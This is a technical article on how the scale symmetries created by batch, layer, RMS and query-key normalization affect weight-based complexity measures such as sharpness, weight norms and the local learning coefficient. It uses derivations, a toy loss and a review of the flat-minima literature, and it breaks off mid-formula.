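# Do complexity measures on neural network weights survive the scale symmetries of normalization layers?

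## Normalization layers and the scale symmetries they create

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Modern networks usually have enough weights that many different settings reach about the same training loss. Some of these settings do well on new data, while others have mostly memorized the training examples. All of them have the same number of weights, so that number can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore try to measure a solution's complexity from the values of the weights and the shape of the loss around them.

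Three families of measure are common. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, or how much the loss rises within a small distance of them. Weight norms measure the size of the weights, and the simplest is the length ‖w‖ of the weight vector. The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Consider the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within some tolerance of the loss at the trained weights. As the tolerance goes to zero, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of the tolerance, and the LLC is the exponent. People use these measures to predict how well a network will generalize, to compare training methods, and to look for moments in training when the network's internal organization changes. The last use is part of developmental interpretability,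 which studies how structure forms in a network during training.

All of these measures take weights as input, but people mostly use them to learn about the function the network computes. If a measure gives different values to two weight settings that compute exactly the same function, it is partly measuring how the weights represent that function. Normalization layers, which nearly every large network contains, create infinitely many weight settings that compute the same function.

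### What the layers compute

A network layer with H neurons receives a vector h and has a weight matrix W with one row wᵢ per neuron. Neuron i computes the summed input aᵢ = wᵢ·h. A normalization layer then standardizes these summed inputs before passing them on.

Batch normalization, the oldest of the common types, standardizes each neuron separately, using the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of its summed input over the minibatch (the handful of training examples that one update uses):

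BN(aᵢ) = gᵢ · (aᵢ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε) + bᵢ

The gain gᵢ and the shift bᵢ are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is zero, multiplying the row wᵢ by some α > 0 also multiplies aᵢ, μᵢ and σᵢ by α, so the quotient doesn't change. Each neuron's row can be rescaled separately, so a layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand independent scales that don't affect the function.

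Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, call a group of weights w scale-invariant if the loss satisfies L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0 while all other parameters stay fixed. Every weight row or convolutional filter in front of a batch normalization layer is scale-invariant. The gains and shifts generally are not, but in the paper's fully normalized ReLU network, the gains and shifts of each batch normalization layer except the last are jointly scale-invariant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so scaling its input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, which the next batch normalization layer divides out.

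Layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, takes its statistics across the neurons of the layer, for one example at a time:

LN(a)ᵢ = gᵢ · (aᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ, with μ = (1/H) Σⱼ aⱼ and σ² = (1/H) Σⱼ (aⱼ − μ)²

In layer normalization, all neurons in a layer share one μ and one σ. Doubling a single row of the weight matrix W changes both, which changes the output of every neuron in the layer. Only a common factor on the whole matrix cancels, so the layer has one free scale, whereas batch normalization would give it H, one per neuron.

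RMSNorm, the usual choice in current language models, leaves out the mean. In the notation of *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), with gains omitted, it is

RMSNorm(a) = √H · a / ‖a‖

so it rescales the vector to a fixed length and keeps its direction. Again the whole matrix in front of it is scale-invariant, and single rows are not.

Query-key normalization applies the same operation inside attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token with vector x, attention computes a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token draws from the second. Query-key normalization replaces this dot product with N(q)·N(k), where N is RMSNorm or a close relative, which makes W_Q and W_K independently scale-invariant. If N acts on each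 attention head separately, each head's block of either matrix can be rescaled independently too.

In all of these cases the normalization comes after the weights. A normalization layer placed before a weight matrix fixes the size of the matrix's input but not its output, and Ba and colleagues note that the invariance to weight scale is then lost. This matters because most transformers today place most of their normalization layers before the weights.

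### Four facts about the derivatives

Let w be a scale-invariant group of weights, so that L(αw) = L(w) with everything else held fixed. We differentiate this identity, writing ∇L for the gradient and H(w) for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss.

Differentiating in α and setting α = 1 gives

w·∇L(w) = 0

The gradient is orthogonal to the weights. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) proves it in this way, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) also derives it through a longer calculation, by backpropagating through a batch normalization layer.

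Differentiating in w gives α∇L(αw) = ∇L(w), or

∇L(αw) = ∇L(w) / α

Weights that are ten times longer have a gradient ten times smaller. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, is an early statement of this scaling. Differentiating in w once more gives

H(αw) = H(w) / α²

so the same weights at ten times the length have a hundredth of the curvature. Finally, take the formula for ∇L(αw) and differentiate it in α at α = 1. The left side gives H(w)w and the right side −∇L(w):

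H(w)w = −∇L(w)

The loss depends only on the direction of w. If w is multiplied by α, a small step of fixed length perpendicular to w turns it through an angle 1/α times as large. The slope of the loss is therefore multiplied by 1/α and its curvature by 1/α².

Ba and colleagues write that doubling the norm of a neuron's weight vector changes the curvature by a factor of ½, but the factor should be ¼. They measure curvature with the Fisher information matrix, a relative of the Hessian that measures how fast the model's output distribution changes as the weights change. In their own formula, the neuron's block of this matrix has the normalizing σ twice in the denominator, which gives ¼, in agreement with the derivation above.

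At a minimum the gradient is zero, so H(w)w = 0 and the Hessian has a flat direction along w, whatever the data. Where the gradient with respect to a scale-invariant group of weights is nonzero, w·H(w)w is still zero, by orthogonality, but H(w)w is not. A symmetric matrix can satisfy both conditions only if it has positive and negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves upward in some direction of those weights and downward in another.

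Rescaling a scale-invariant weight vector w to αw changes different blocks of the network's Hessian by different factors. The block of second derivatives in w is multiplied by 1/α², the mixed block in w and the remaining parameters θ by 1/α, and the block in θ alone does not change. The change in the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian therefore depends on which block dominates it.

Ordinary training also rescales the weights. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η moves w at a right angle to itself, so by Pythagoras the new squared length is ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖². Sun and colleagues conclude that the norm keeps growing during training unless weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, counteracts this growth. Two runs can reach much the same function with different norms. A growing norm also lowers the effective learning rate, which is the step size relative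 to the size of the weights.

### A loss with two weights

All of this fits into an example small enough to work out by hand:

L(w₁, w₂) = 1 − w₁/‖w‖

We can read L as the loss of a small normalized network whose output is the unit vector w/‖w‖ and whose target is (1, 0). L is half the squared distance between the two, so L = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the first axis. Multiplying both weights by α > 0 does not change θ, so the pair (w₁, w₂) is scale-invariant.

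The loss reaches its minimum, zero, at every point (ρ, 0) with ρ > 0. These points form an orbit, the set of all weight settings that a symmetry produces from one setting. This orbit is a ray from the origin, excluding the origin itself, and every point on it gives the output (1, 0).

To get the curvature at (ρ, 0), move the second weight by a small amount t. The loss becomes 1 − ρ/√(ρ² + t²), which is t²/(2ρ²) to leading order. Moving the first weight changes nothing, and the mixed derivative is zero. The Hessian is therefore

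H(ρ, 0) = diag(0, 1/ρ²)

The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the flat direction along w. The other eigenvalue is 1 at ρ = 1, 0.01 at ρ = 10 and 100 at ρ = 0.1. Used as a measure of complexity, it would vary by a factor of 10,000 across these values of ρ, even though the function is the same.

At (0, ρ), which is not a minimum, the output is a quarter turn away from the target. The gradient there is (−1/ρ, 0), which is perpendicular to w. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and 1/ρ² in both off-diagonal entries, so its eigenvalues are 1/ρ² and −1/ρ². Multiplying it by w gives H(w)w = (1/ρ, 0) = −∇L(w), as scale invariance requires.

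### Symmetries that look similar

Normalization is one of several reasons a network's weights can change without changing its function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these symmetries by architecture. The ones most easily confused with scale invariance affect complexity measures differently.

ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry even without normalization layers. Multiplying the weights coming into a hidden neuron by α > 0 and dividing the weights going out of it by α leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU passes positive factors through. The same holds for a whole layer W₁ and the next layer W₂, though neither layer is scale-invariant alone. Differentiating L(αW₁, W₂/α) at α = 1 gives W₁·∇₁L = W₂·∇₂L, where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to the two layers. The two products are equal, but they need not be zero,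 as they would be if each layer were scale-invariant. As α varies, the total squared norm α²‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²/α² has a minimum of 2‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ and grows without limit in both directions. Along the ray of a scale-invariant group, the norm has no minimum and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Layer normalization also has a shift symmetry. Adding the same vector to every row of W moves each summed input by the same amount, and the layer removes this change when it subtracts the mean over neurons. Sun and colleagues describe the layer as first centring the rows of W and then rescaling. Each orbit of the shift symmetry is a flat plane, and translating the weights along it leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient and the Hessian are the same at all of its points. The shift therefore changes the weight norm but not the curvature in the raw weights. RMSNorm lacks this symmetry because it subtracts no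 mean. A softmax output layer has it, since adding a constant to all of the softmax inputs doesn't change the output.

Attention has a much larger family of symmetries. The scores depend on queries and keys only through dot products, so one can transform all queries of a head by any invertible matrix and undo it in the keys. For a head of width d, this family has d² dimensions, or 4,096 at width 64. It includes stretching along one axis and squeezing along another, so it can distort norms and curvatures in far more ways than a single factor α. Many language models lose most of this family because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. Only matrices that commute with those rotations still cancel. *Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) reports an earlier characterization of what typically remains, which is one complex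 number for each pair of coordinates, or 64 dimensions at width 64. Query-key normalization also shrinks the family. A general invertible matrix changes the lengths of different tokens' queries by different factors, and dividing by these new lengths changes the scores. Without rotary encoding or learned gains, the rotations and reflections of the head survive because they preserve all lengths. Normalization also adds a symmetry, since W_Q and W_K can each be rescaled independently without changing the scores.

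In nearly every network, permuting hidden neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry only reorders the weights, so it does not change ordinary norms or Hessian eigenvalues.

### How far the symmetry holds in real networks

The derivations so far set ε to zero. When ε is positive, scaling the weights by α has the same effect as keeping them fixed and replacing ε by ε/α². This changes the output very little unless the weights are very small. With ε under the root, the toy loss becomes 1 − w₁/√(‖w‖² + ε). For ε = 10⁻⁵, the loss is about 0.000005 at (1, 0) and about 0.047 at (0.01, 0), whereas it was zero at both points before. The loss now falls slightly as ρ grows, so the ray no longer contains a minimum.

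After training, a network with batch normalization usually uses averages stored during training instead of statistics from the current batch. Rescaling wᵢ without updating the stored mean and variance therefore changes the function. To preserve the symmetry, the stored values must be rescaled to match the weights or recomputed. With that correction, and up to ε, the symmetry is close to exact in batch-normalized image networks and covers every layer directly followed by normalization.

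Transformers are a different matter. A typical block has the pre-norm form

h′ = h + F(Norm(h))

where h is the residual stream, the running vector that each block reads from and adds to, and F is either attention or a small feed-forward network. The norm sits in front of F. What F produces goes straight into a sum. Multiplying the last matrix in F by α makes its contribution larger relative to h, and no later norm can undo that, because it only ever sees the sum.

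In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine each part of the architecture and conclude that multiplying all of its matrices by a common factor changes the function. In the value–output path of attention, W_V and W_O multiply each other, so a factor c on both becomes c² on the path. The feed-forward network in Llama-style models is a SwiGLU, which computes [SiLU(hW_G) ⊙ (hW_U)]W_D, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but scaling its input does not scale its output by the same factor. The token embeddings set the initial size of the residual stream, and the output matrix sets the size of the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Doubling the logits makes the model more confident, which changes the loss.

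The table gives the result for a pre-norm transformer of this kind, without biases and with ε neglected. If a group is not scale-invariant by itself, a change elsewhere can often compensate for rescaling it, as the formulas above show.

| Weights | Scale-invariant alone? | Rescaling that leaves the function unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K with query-key normalization | Yes, each of them | Any positive factor on either |
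| W_Q and W_K without it | No | α on one, 1/α on the other |
| W_V and W_O | No | α on one, 1/α on the other |
| SwiGLU gate matrix W_G | No | None by a scale factor |
| SwiGLU matrices W_U and W_D | No | α on one, 1/α on the other |
| Gains of a norm in front of a block | No | α on the gains, 1/α on every matrix that reads from them |
| Token embeddings | No | Only together with all W_O and W_D |
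| Output matrix | No | α on it, 1/α on the gains of the final norm |

As the entry for token embeddings suggests, some matrices are scale-invariant only as a group. The embeddings and all the matrices that write into the residual stream (every W_O and W_D) form one such group. Multiplying them all by the same α makes the initial stream α times larger. Each block's contribution also becomes α times larger, because the norm in front of the block removes the factor from its input and the rescaled output matrix restores it. The final norm then removes the factor from the whole stream. This symmetry requires separate embedding and output matrices. Many smaller models use one matrix for both, so the rescaling multiplies their logits by α.

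A transformer with query-key normalization has exact scale symmetry, up to ε, in two of the seven matrices of a block, and joint or compensating symmetries in most of the rest. Papers on optimizers, however, often treat all hidden matrices as scale-invariant. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) makes this assumption but calls it a strong idealisation, because biases, residual connections, weight decay and the unnormalized last layer all break it. Weight decay breaks it only in the sense that training then depends on the norm of the weights. The function at given weights, and the loss without the penalty term, are as invariant as before.

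Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization*, tested this approximation on a Llama-style model with 124 million parameters. In four training runs, they rescaled the 60 attention and feed-forward matrices at six points between update 3,000 and update 189,000, and evaluated the same 32,768 held-out tokens immediately before and after each rescaling. The largest change in loss over the 24 comparisons was 0.00025 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), compared with a total loss a little above 3. This is reassuring for their purpose, but no matrix's norm changed by more than 0.07%, so the test shows only that the loss is nearly constant under rescaling very close to the trained weights. Doubling a feed-forward matrix, which they did not test, should change the loss considerably, given the architecture.

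Graldi and colleagues also tracked w·∇L for each matrix. This quantity is the rate at which the loss changes with a relative change in the matrix's norm, and it is exactly zero under scale invariance. It was small after the warm-up phase at the start of training, with the largest spikes near the end of warm-up. This evidence is also local, and it is weak at a trained minimum because the gradient there is close to zero in every direction.

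Researchers who want the symmetry to hold exactly have to build it in. *HyperTransfer* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) does this by adding an RMSNorm after every linear layer in the attention and feed-forward parts of a GPT-2-style network. It also uses a second network, closer to common practice, in which only queries and keys are normalized after their projection, and treats the second as not scale-invariant. The first network is better for testing a complexity measure because rescaling doesn't change its function, so any resulting change in the measure is an artefact. In an ordinary transformer, one must first check that the rescaling did not change the function.

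This does not fix measures that depend on the scale of the weights, because the compensating rescalings in the table are also exact in ordinary transformers and change norms and curvatures just as freely.

### What a measure has to do

A complexity measure should take the same value at any two weight settings connected by a symmetry, because they compute the same function. On the toy loss, ‖w‖ and the largest Hessian eigenvalue both fail this requirement. At (ρ, 0) they equal ρ and 1/ρ², so both change with ρ. Invariance is always relative to a particular symmetry. A quantity can be constant under the scaling of one neuron's weights and still change under the matrix symmetries of attention.

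A measure must be constant on each orbit, but it must also distinguish different functions. The number of weights in a network is constant on every orbit, yet it can't be used to compare two solutions of the same architecture. Another way to make a measure constant is to replace the norm of the weights with the smallest norm anywhere on the orbit. For two ReLU layers without normalization, this gives 2‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ for the squared norm, which differs from one solution to another and may well carry information. For a scale-invariant group of weights, the same method gives zero for every function, because the weights can be shrunk toward zero without changing the function, so the measure no longer distinguishes between solutions.

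The measure must also be reliably computable on a network of realistic size, without the result depending on arbitrary settings of the method. The LLC is defined as a limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero, but on large networks researchers instead estimate it from the average loss of weights that a random sampler visits near the trained ones. The sampler takes steps of a certain length in the raw weights. On the toy loss, a sideways step of a given length turns the weights a lot at ρ = 0.1 and hardly at all at ρ = 10. Whether the LLC is constant on an orbit is therefore a separate question from whether its estimate is, and normalization is relevant to both questions because it adds a flat direction to the loss.

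## Sharpness in the raw weights

The largest Hessian eigenvalue changes with ρ on the toy loss, but other measures of sharpness might do better. All the measures in this section are raw, meaning they use distance in the ordinary coordinates of the weights, so moving a weight by 0.01 counts the same whether the weight is 0.1 or 100.

### Five versions of sharpness

Let H be the Hessian at the trained weights w, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. Papers commonly use one of these numbers:

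- the largest eigenvalue λ₁, which is the curvature in the steepest direction
- the trace, tr H = Σ λᵢ, which adds up the curvature in all directions
- the log-determinant, log det H = Σ log λᵢ
- the worst-case rise, which is the maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ of length at most r
- the average rise, which is the mean of L(w + δ) − L(w) when δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate

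At a minimum of the loss, when the radius r and the noise scale s are small, the worst-case rise is about r²λ₁/2 and the average rise is about s² tr H/2, where H is the Hessian and λ₁ is its largest eigenvalue. Both are special cases of formulas that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) give in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. According to *Flatness After All?* (2025), researchers first favoured the largest eigenvalue, but the trace is now the leading choice.

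The log-determinant measures the volume of a basin. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) treat stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as a random process that settles into an equilibrium. Under restrictive assumptions, the odds of then finding SGD in minimum A rather than an equally deep minimum B are √(det H_B / det H_A), which favours the wider basin.

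### Why flat minima might generalize

The classic argument comes from the minimum description length principle in data compression, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied this principle to neural networks by counting the bits needed to describe the weights.

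Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, connected the bit count to the shape of the loss. They fix a tolerable training error and draw a box around the weights, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the error stays tolerable. Half the edge along weight i, written Δwᵢ, is the precision that this weight needs. In a sharp minimum the weights need many digits, while in a flat one many of them can be rough. The description length is

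B = −Σ log Δwᵢ

so a larger box means a shorter description, and by the principle a shorter description means less overfitting. The argument also needs two assumptions about the data. Minima of the training error must lie close to weights that would be probable given the true relation, and modelling that relation must not require every weight to be exact.

Their algorithm minimizes the training error plus a multiple of B. They compared it with ordinary backpropagation on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, running both methods from the same ten starting points. The test error of ordinary backpropagation was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, while the test error of their method was at most 0.25 points above it.

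Picking a value to within Δ from a range of width R takes about log(R/Δ) bits, but B includes only the Δ term. A weight near 10 given to within 0.1 needs as many digits as a weight near 1 given to within 0.01, yet B assigns the first one fewer bits. This matters little as long as weights can't grow without changing the function. The networks in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's recurrent and stock-market experiments had sigmoid units, for which multiplying the input by a positive factor doesn't multiply the output by the same factor, as it does for ReLU.

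### The critique of Dinh and colleagues

With ReLU, weights can grow for free. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, built their critique on this. For a network with one hidden layer and weights (θ₁, θ₂), it runs as follows:

1. By the ReLU rescaling symmetry, (αθ₁, θ₂/α) computes the same function as (θ₁, θ₂) for every α > 0.
2. Weight settings that compute the same function make the same predictions on new data, so they generalize equally well.
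3. Differentiating L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L(θ₁, θ₂) twice shows what happens to the Hessian. Rescaling divides the θ₁ block by α², multiplies the θ₂ block by α² and leaves the mixed block alone.
4. At a minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some diagonal entry γ is positive. Suppose it belongs to θ₁. Rescaling turns it into γ/α², and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry. A small enough α therefore pushes λ₁ above any bound, and the trace with it.

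So every such minimum has arbitrarily sharp equivalents. If minimum A is flatter than minimum B and generalizes better, some equivalent of A is sharper than B and generalizes just as well as A.

Rescaling can also inflate the worst-case rise in loss within a ball of radius r. Choosing α = r/‖θ₁‖ shrinks the first layer to length r, so the ball contains a point where that layer is zero. The network's output there doesn't depend on the input, so the loss is high. Ignoring a few large eigenvalues and checking whether most directions are flat doesn't help either, because in deeper networks rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Measuring the volume of the connected low-loss region makes all minima look equally flat, because the region stretches along the whole orbit and has infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues found no such counterexample for the worst-case rise within a random subspace.

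ReLU rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. If the two blocks have traces T₁ and T₂, the total after rescaling is T₁/α² + α²T₂, which can't go below 2√(T₁T₂). *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves the corresponding result for linear networks, where the flattest minimum is the balanced one, with equal singular values across layers. For example, with two single weights a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)², the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

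### Under normalization one factor is enough

Normalization removes that limit. If w is scale-invariant, one can multiply it by α without changing any other weight, so no other layer gets sharper. Dinh and colleagues make this point for weight normalization, which writes each weight vector as a length times v/‖v‖ and so makes the loss scale-invariant in v. They conclude that every minimum is equivalent both to an infinitely sharp one and to an infinitely flat one when sharpness is measured by the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues in v. *BN-invariant Sharpness Regularizes the Training Model to Better Generalization* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves for batch normalization that the worst-case rise in the loss depends on the scale of the weights, again by shrinking a layer until the ball reaches zero.

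Since H(αw) = H(w)/α², a block with largest eigenvalue 100 at norm 1 has largest eigenvalue 1 at norm 10, and its trace also falls by a factor of 100. Because L(αw + δ) = L(w + δ/α), multiplying the weights by α has exactly the same effect on the two rises in loss as dividing the radius or the noise level by α, whatever its size.

On the toy loss at (ρ, 0), the worst-case rise is 1 − √(1 − r²/ρ²) when r is smaller than ρ. When r is larger than ρ, the ball extends past the origin to points where the output is the exact opposite of the target, and the rise jumps to 2, the highest value the loss can take.

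| Version of sharpness | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Trace | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Log-determinant | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Worst-case rise, r = 0.5 | 2 | 0.134 | 0.00125 |
| Average rise, s = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The log-determinant is constant but useless, because it is −∞ at every minimum of every network with scale-invariant weights. The loss is flat along w, which gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue. The underlying volume formula assumes that the loss rises in every direction from the minimum, but here it stays constant along the ray. Adding an L2 penalty proportional to ‖w‖² doesn't fix this. The toy loss plus the penalty keeps falling as ρ shrinks toward zero, so there is no longer a minimum around which to compute the volume.

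Dropping the zero eigenvalues and summing the logarithms of the rest gives a finite number, but it depends on the scale of the weights. If a scale-invariant block has k nonzero eigenvalues, multiplying the block by α changes the sum by −2k log α. For k = 1,000 and α = 10, the sum drops by about 4,605. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue also gives a finite number, but it depends on both the constant and ρ.

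In a network where only some weights are scale-invariant, shrinking those weights can still make the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian arbitrarily large. Growing them can reduce that eigenvalue only to a limit, because it can't fall below the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian block for the remaining parameters.

The effect is easy to produce in a real network. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled an image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool it. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1990. Scaling the model by 2 reduced this to 505, and scaling it by 0.5 raised it to 7936. Its robustness did not change. If the eigenvalue scaled exactly as 1/α², where α is the scaling factor, the values would be 497.5 and 7960.

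### Does training reach the rescaled minima?

The usual reply to Dinh and colleagues is that their sharp minima exist but don't matter, because nobody trains a network and then multiplies a layer by 0.001. Jastrzębski and colleagues write that "SGD does not target them". *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples pathological and cites Jiang and colleagues' comparison of more than 40 complexity measures, in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the same comparison as evidence that the standard definitions of sharpness correlate poorly with generalization, so it leaves the value of raw sharpness as a predictor largely unresolved.

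For ReLU rescaling, some theory supports the reply. The identity W₁·∇₁L = W₂·∇₂L means that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, changes ‖W₁‖² and ‖W₂‖² at the same rate. Their difference stays fixed, so layers that start balanced stay balanced, and in the linear case the balanced minima are the flat ones. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) reports that gradient descent and SGD tend to end at balanced solutions. But an initial imbalance also persists under gradient flow. In the small model of *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), layer imbalance and dataset difficulty together determine how sharp the final minimum is. SGD also doesn't always pick the flatter minimum. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a loss on which SGD, if it converges at all,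 converges to the sharper one.

For scale-invariant weights, the reply is much weaker. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖ itself constant, because w·∇L = 0, so whatever norm the initialization happened to give stays, and the curvature depends on it. In real training, each finite step adds η²‖∇L‖² to the squared norm, while weight decay of strength β removes about 2ηβ‖w‖². Let G be the typical gradient length at norm 1, so that ‖∇L‖ = G/‖w‖. The two effects balance when

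‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2β)

Raw curvature is proportional to 1/‖w‖², and therefore to √(β/η)/G. If two runs find the same function and have the same G, quadrupling the learning rate in one of them halves its curvature, while quadrupling the weight decay doubles it. If the extra weight decay also improved generalization, the sharper network would be the one that generalizes better.

This affects how to interpret some of the evidence for flat minima. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer batch-normalized networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with learning rates η from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes S from 25 to 1,000. Higher η/S went with a lower largest eigenvalue and better generalization. But when minibatch noise dominates the gradient, G² is proportional to 1/S, so the formula above makes ‖w‖⁴ proportional to η/S. Longer weights alone would then give lower curvature at higher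 η/S, even if every run had found the same function. The runs generalized differently, so they did not all find the same function, and the last layer of such a network is usually not scale-invariant. Still, the eigenvalue alone doesn't distinguish a flatter solution from a longer weight vector.

Zhang and Louis (2025) prove in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* that two training runs of a fully scale-invariant network can compute the same function at every step while their weights grow apart in scale. The first run uses a fixed learning rate η and weight decay β. The second uses an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule. After t steps, the second run's weights are α⁻ᵗ times those of the first, for some α slightly below 1. Without momentum, α can be 1 − ηβ, and the second run needs no weight decay. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.0005,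 the second run's weights are about 148 times larger than the first's after 100,000 steps, and its raw curvature is about 22,000 times lower. Zhang and Louis tested this on a normalized network trained on handwritten digits, using measures that depend on the weight norm rather than the Hessian. The measures rose by orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10%.

Exponentially growing learning rates are unusual, but researchers often sweep over ordinary learning rates to get a set of networks to compare. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) describes such a sweep on biological prediction tasks. The largest eigenvalue seemed strongly related to another proxy for generalization, but the relation collapsed after the analysis controlled for the learning rate, which raised the proxy and lowered the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue made up only 12–14%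 of the trace at the median, but measuring the rest of the curvature did not help. The learning rate can also affect curvature in ways other than through the weight norm, so this is evidence of confounding but not specifically of rescaling.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable in a generalization measure but not required, because rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function. That is true, but it is a weak justification for using raw sharpness in normalized networks, because ordinary training constantly moves the weights along this particular symmetry. Anyone comparing raw sharpness between runs should at least report the norms of the scale-invariant weights, or rescale them to a common norm before measuring. The dependence on norm is useful only for studying the optimizer,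 which updates the raw weights and becomes unstable when the raw curvature is too high for its step size.

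## Sharpness measured relative to the size of the weights

Bringing every scale-invariant group of weights to length 1 before measuring its curvature amounts to a small change in the definition of sharpness. Since H(αw) = H(w)/α², taking α = 1/‖w‖ gives

H(w/‖w‖) = ‖w‖² H(w)

One can multiply the Hessian H by the squared norm of the weights w without rescaling the weights themselves. Replacing w by αw multiplies ‖w‖² by α² and divides H by α², so the product stays the same. The largest eigenvalue of ‖w‖²H is called spherical sharpness in studies of training dynamics.

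Measuring sharpness relative to ‖w‖ also works for steps of finite size. If the perturbation δ can have length up to r‖w‖ instead of r, each δ allowed at w corresponds to αδ at αw. Since L(αw + αδ) = L(w + δ), the worst-case rise in loss is the same at both points. On the toy loss, ‖w‖²λ₁ is 1 at every (ρ, 0), and the worst-case rise for r = 0.5 is always 0.134, whereas raw sharpness had this value only at ρ = 1.

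A real network has many groups of weights that can be rescaled separately. Let D(w) be a diagonal matrix that gives, for each weight, the size relative to which it may move. A rescaling multiplies the weights by a diagonal matrix A with positive entries, and the Hessian H becomes A⁻¹HA⁻¹. The product DHD therefore stays the same if

D(Aw) = A D(w)

In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) state this condition in an equivalent form and prove that it also makes the worst-case rise invariant. They point out that the norm of a whole layer does not satisfy it. If a batch-normalized layer has two neurons whose weight rows both have length 1, multiplying the first row by 10 raises the layer's squared norm from 2 to 101. The second row and its curvature do not change, but that curvature times the layer's squared norm becomes about 50 times larger.

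### Four constructions

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derive the scaling from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the test error of a network with random noise on its weights. The bound adds two costs. One is the training loss under the noise, which grows with the noise. The other is the divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a prior distribution, which shrinks as both become wider. For one weight matrix W with Gaussian noise of variance σ², and a prior of the same variance centred on zero, the sum is to second order

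Tσ² + ‖W‖²/(2λσ²)

plus constants. Here T is the trace of the Hessian block for W, and λ is a positive constant in the bound. Raw sharpness corresponds to setting σ² = 1 for every matrix and dropping the second term. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead choose σ² after training, at the price of a small constant in the bound. The best choice is σ² = ‖W‖/√(2λT), and the sum is then proportional to √(‖W‖²T). Adding this up over the matrices gives matrix-normalized sharpness:

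Σₗ √(‖Wₗ‖² Tₗ)

This cancels a factor on a whole matrix but not on a single row. Their final measure, normalized sharpness, therefore gives each row i a scale σᵢ and each column j a scale σ′ⱼ. For each matrix it is the minimum over these scales of

Σᵢⱼ [ hᵢⱼ(σᵢσ′ⱼ)² + Wᵢⱼ²/(2λ(σᵢσ′ⱼ)²) ]

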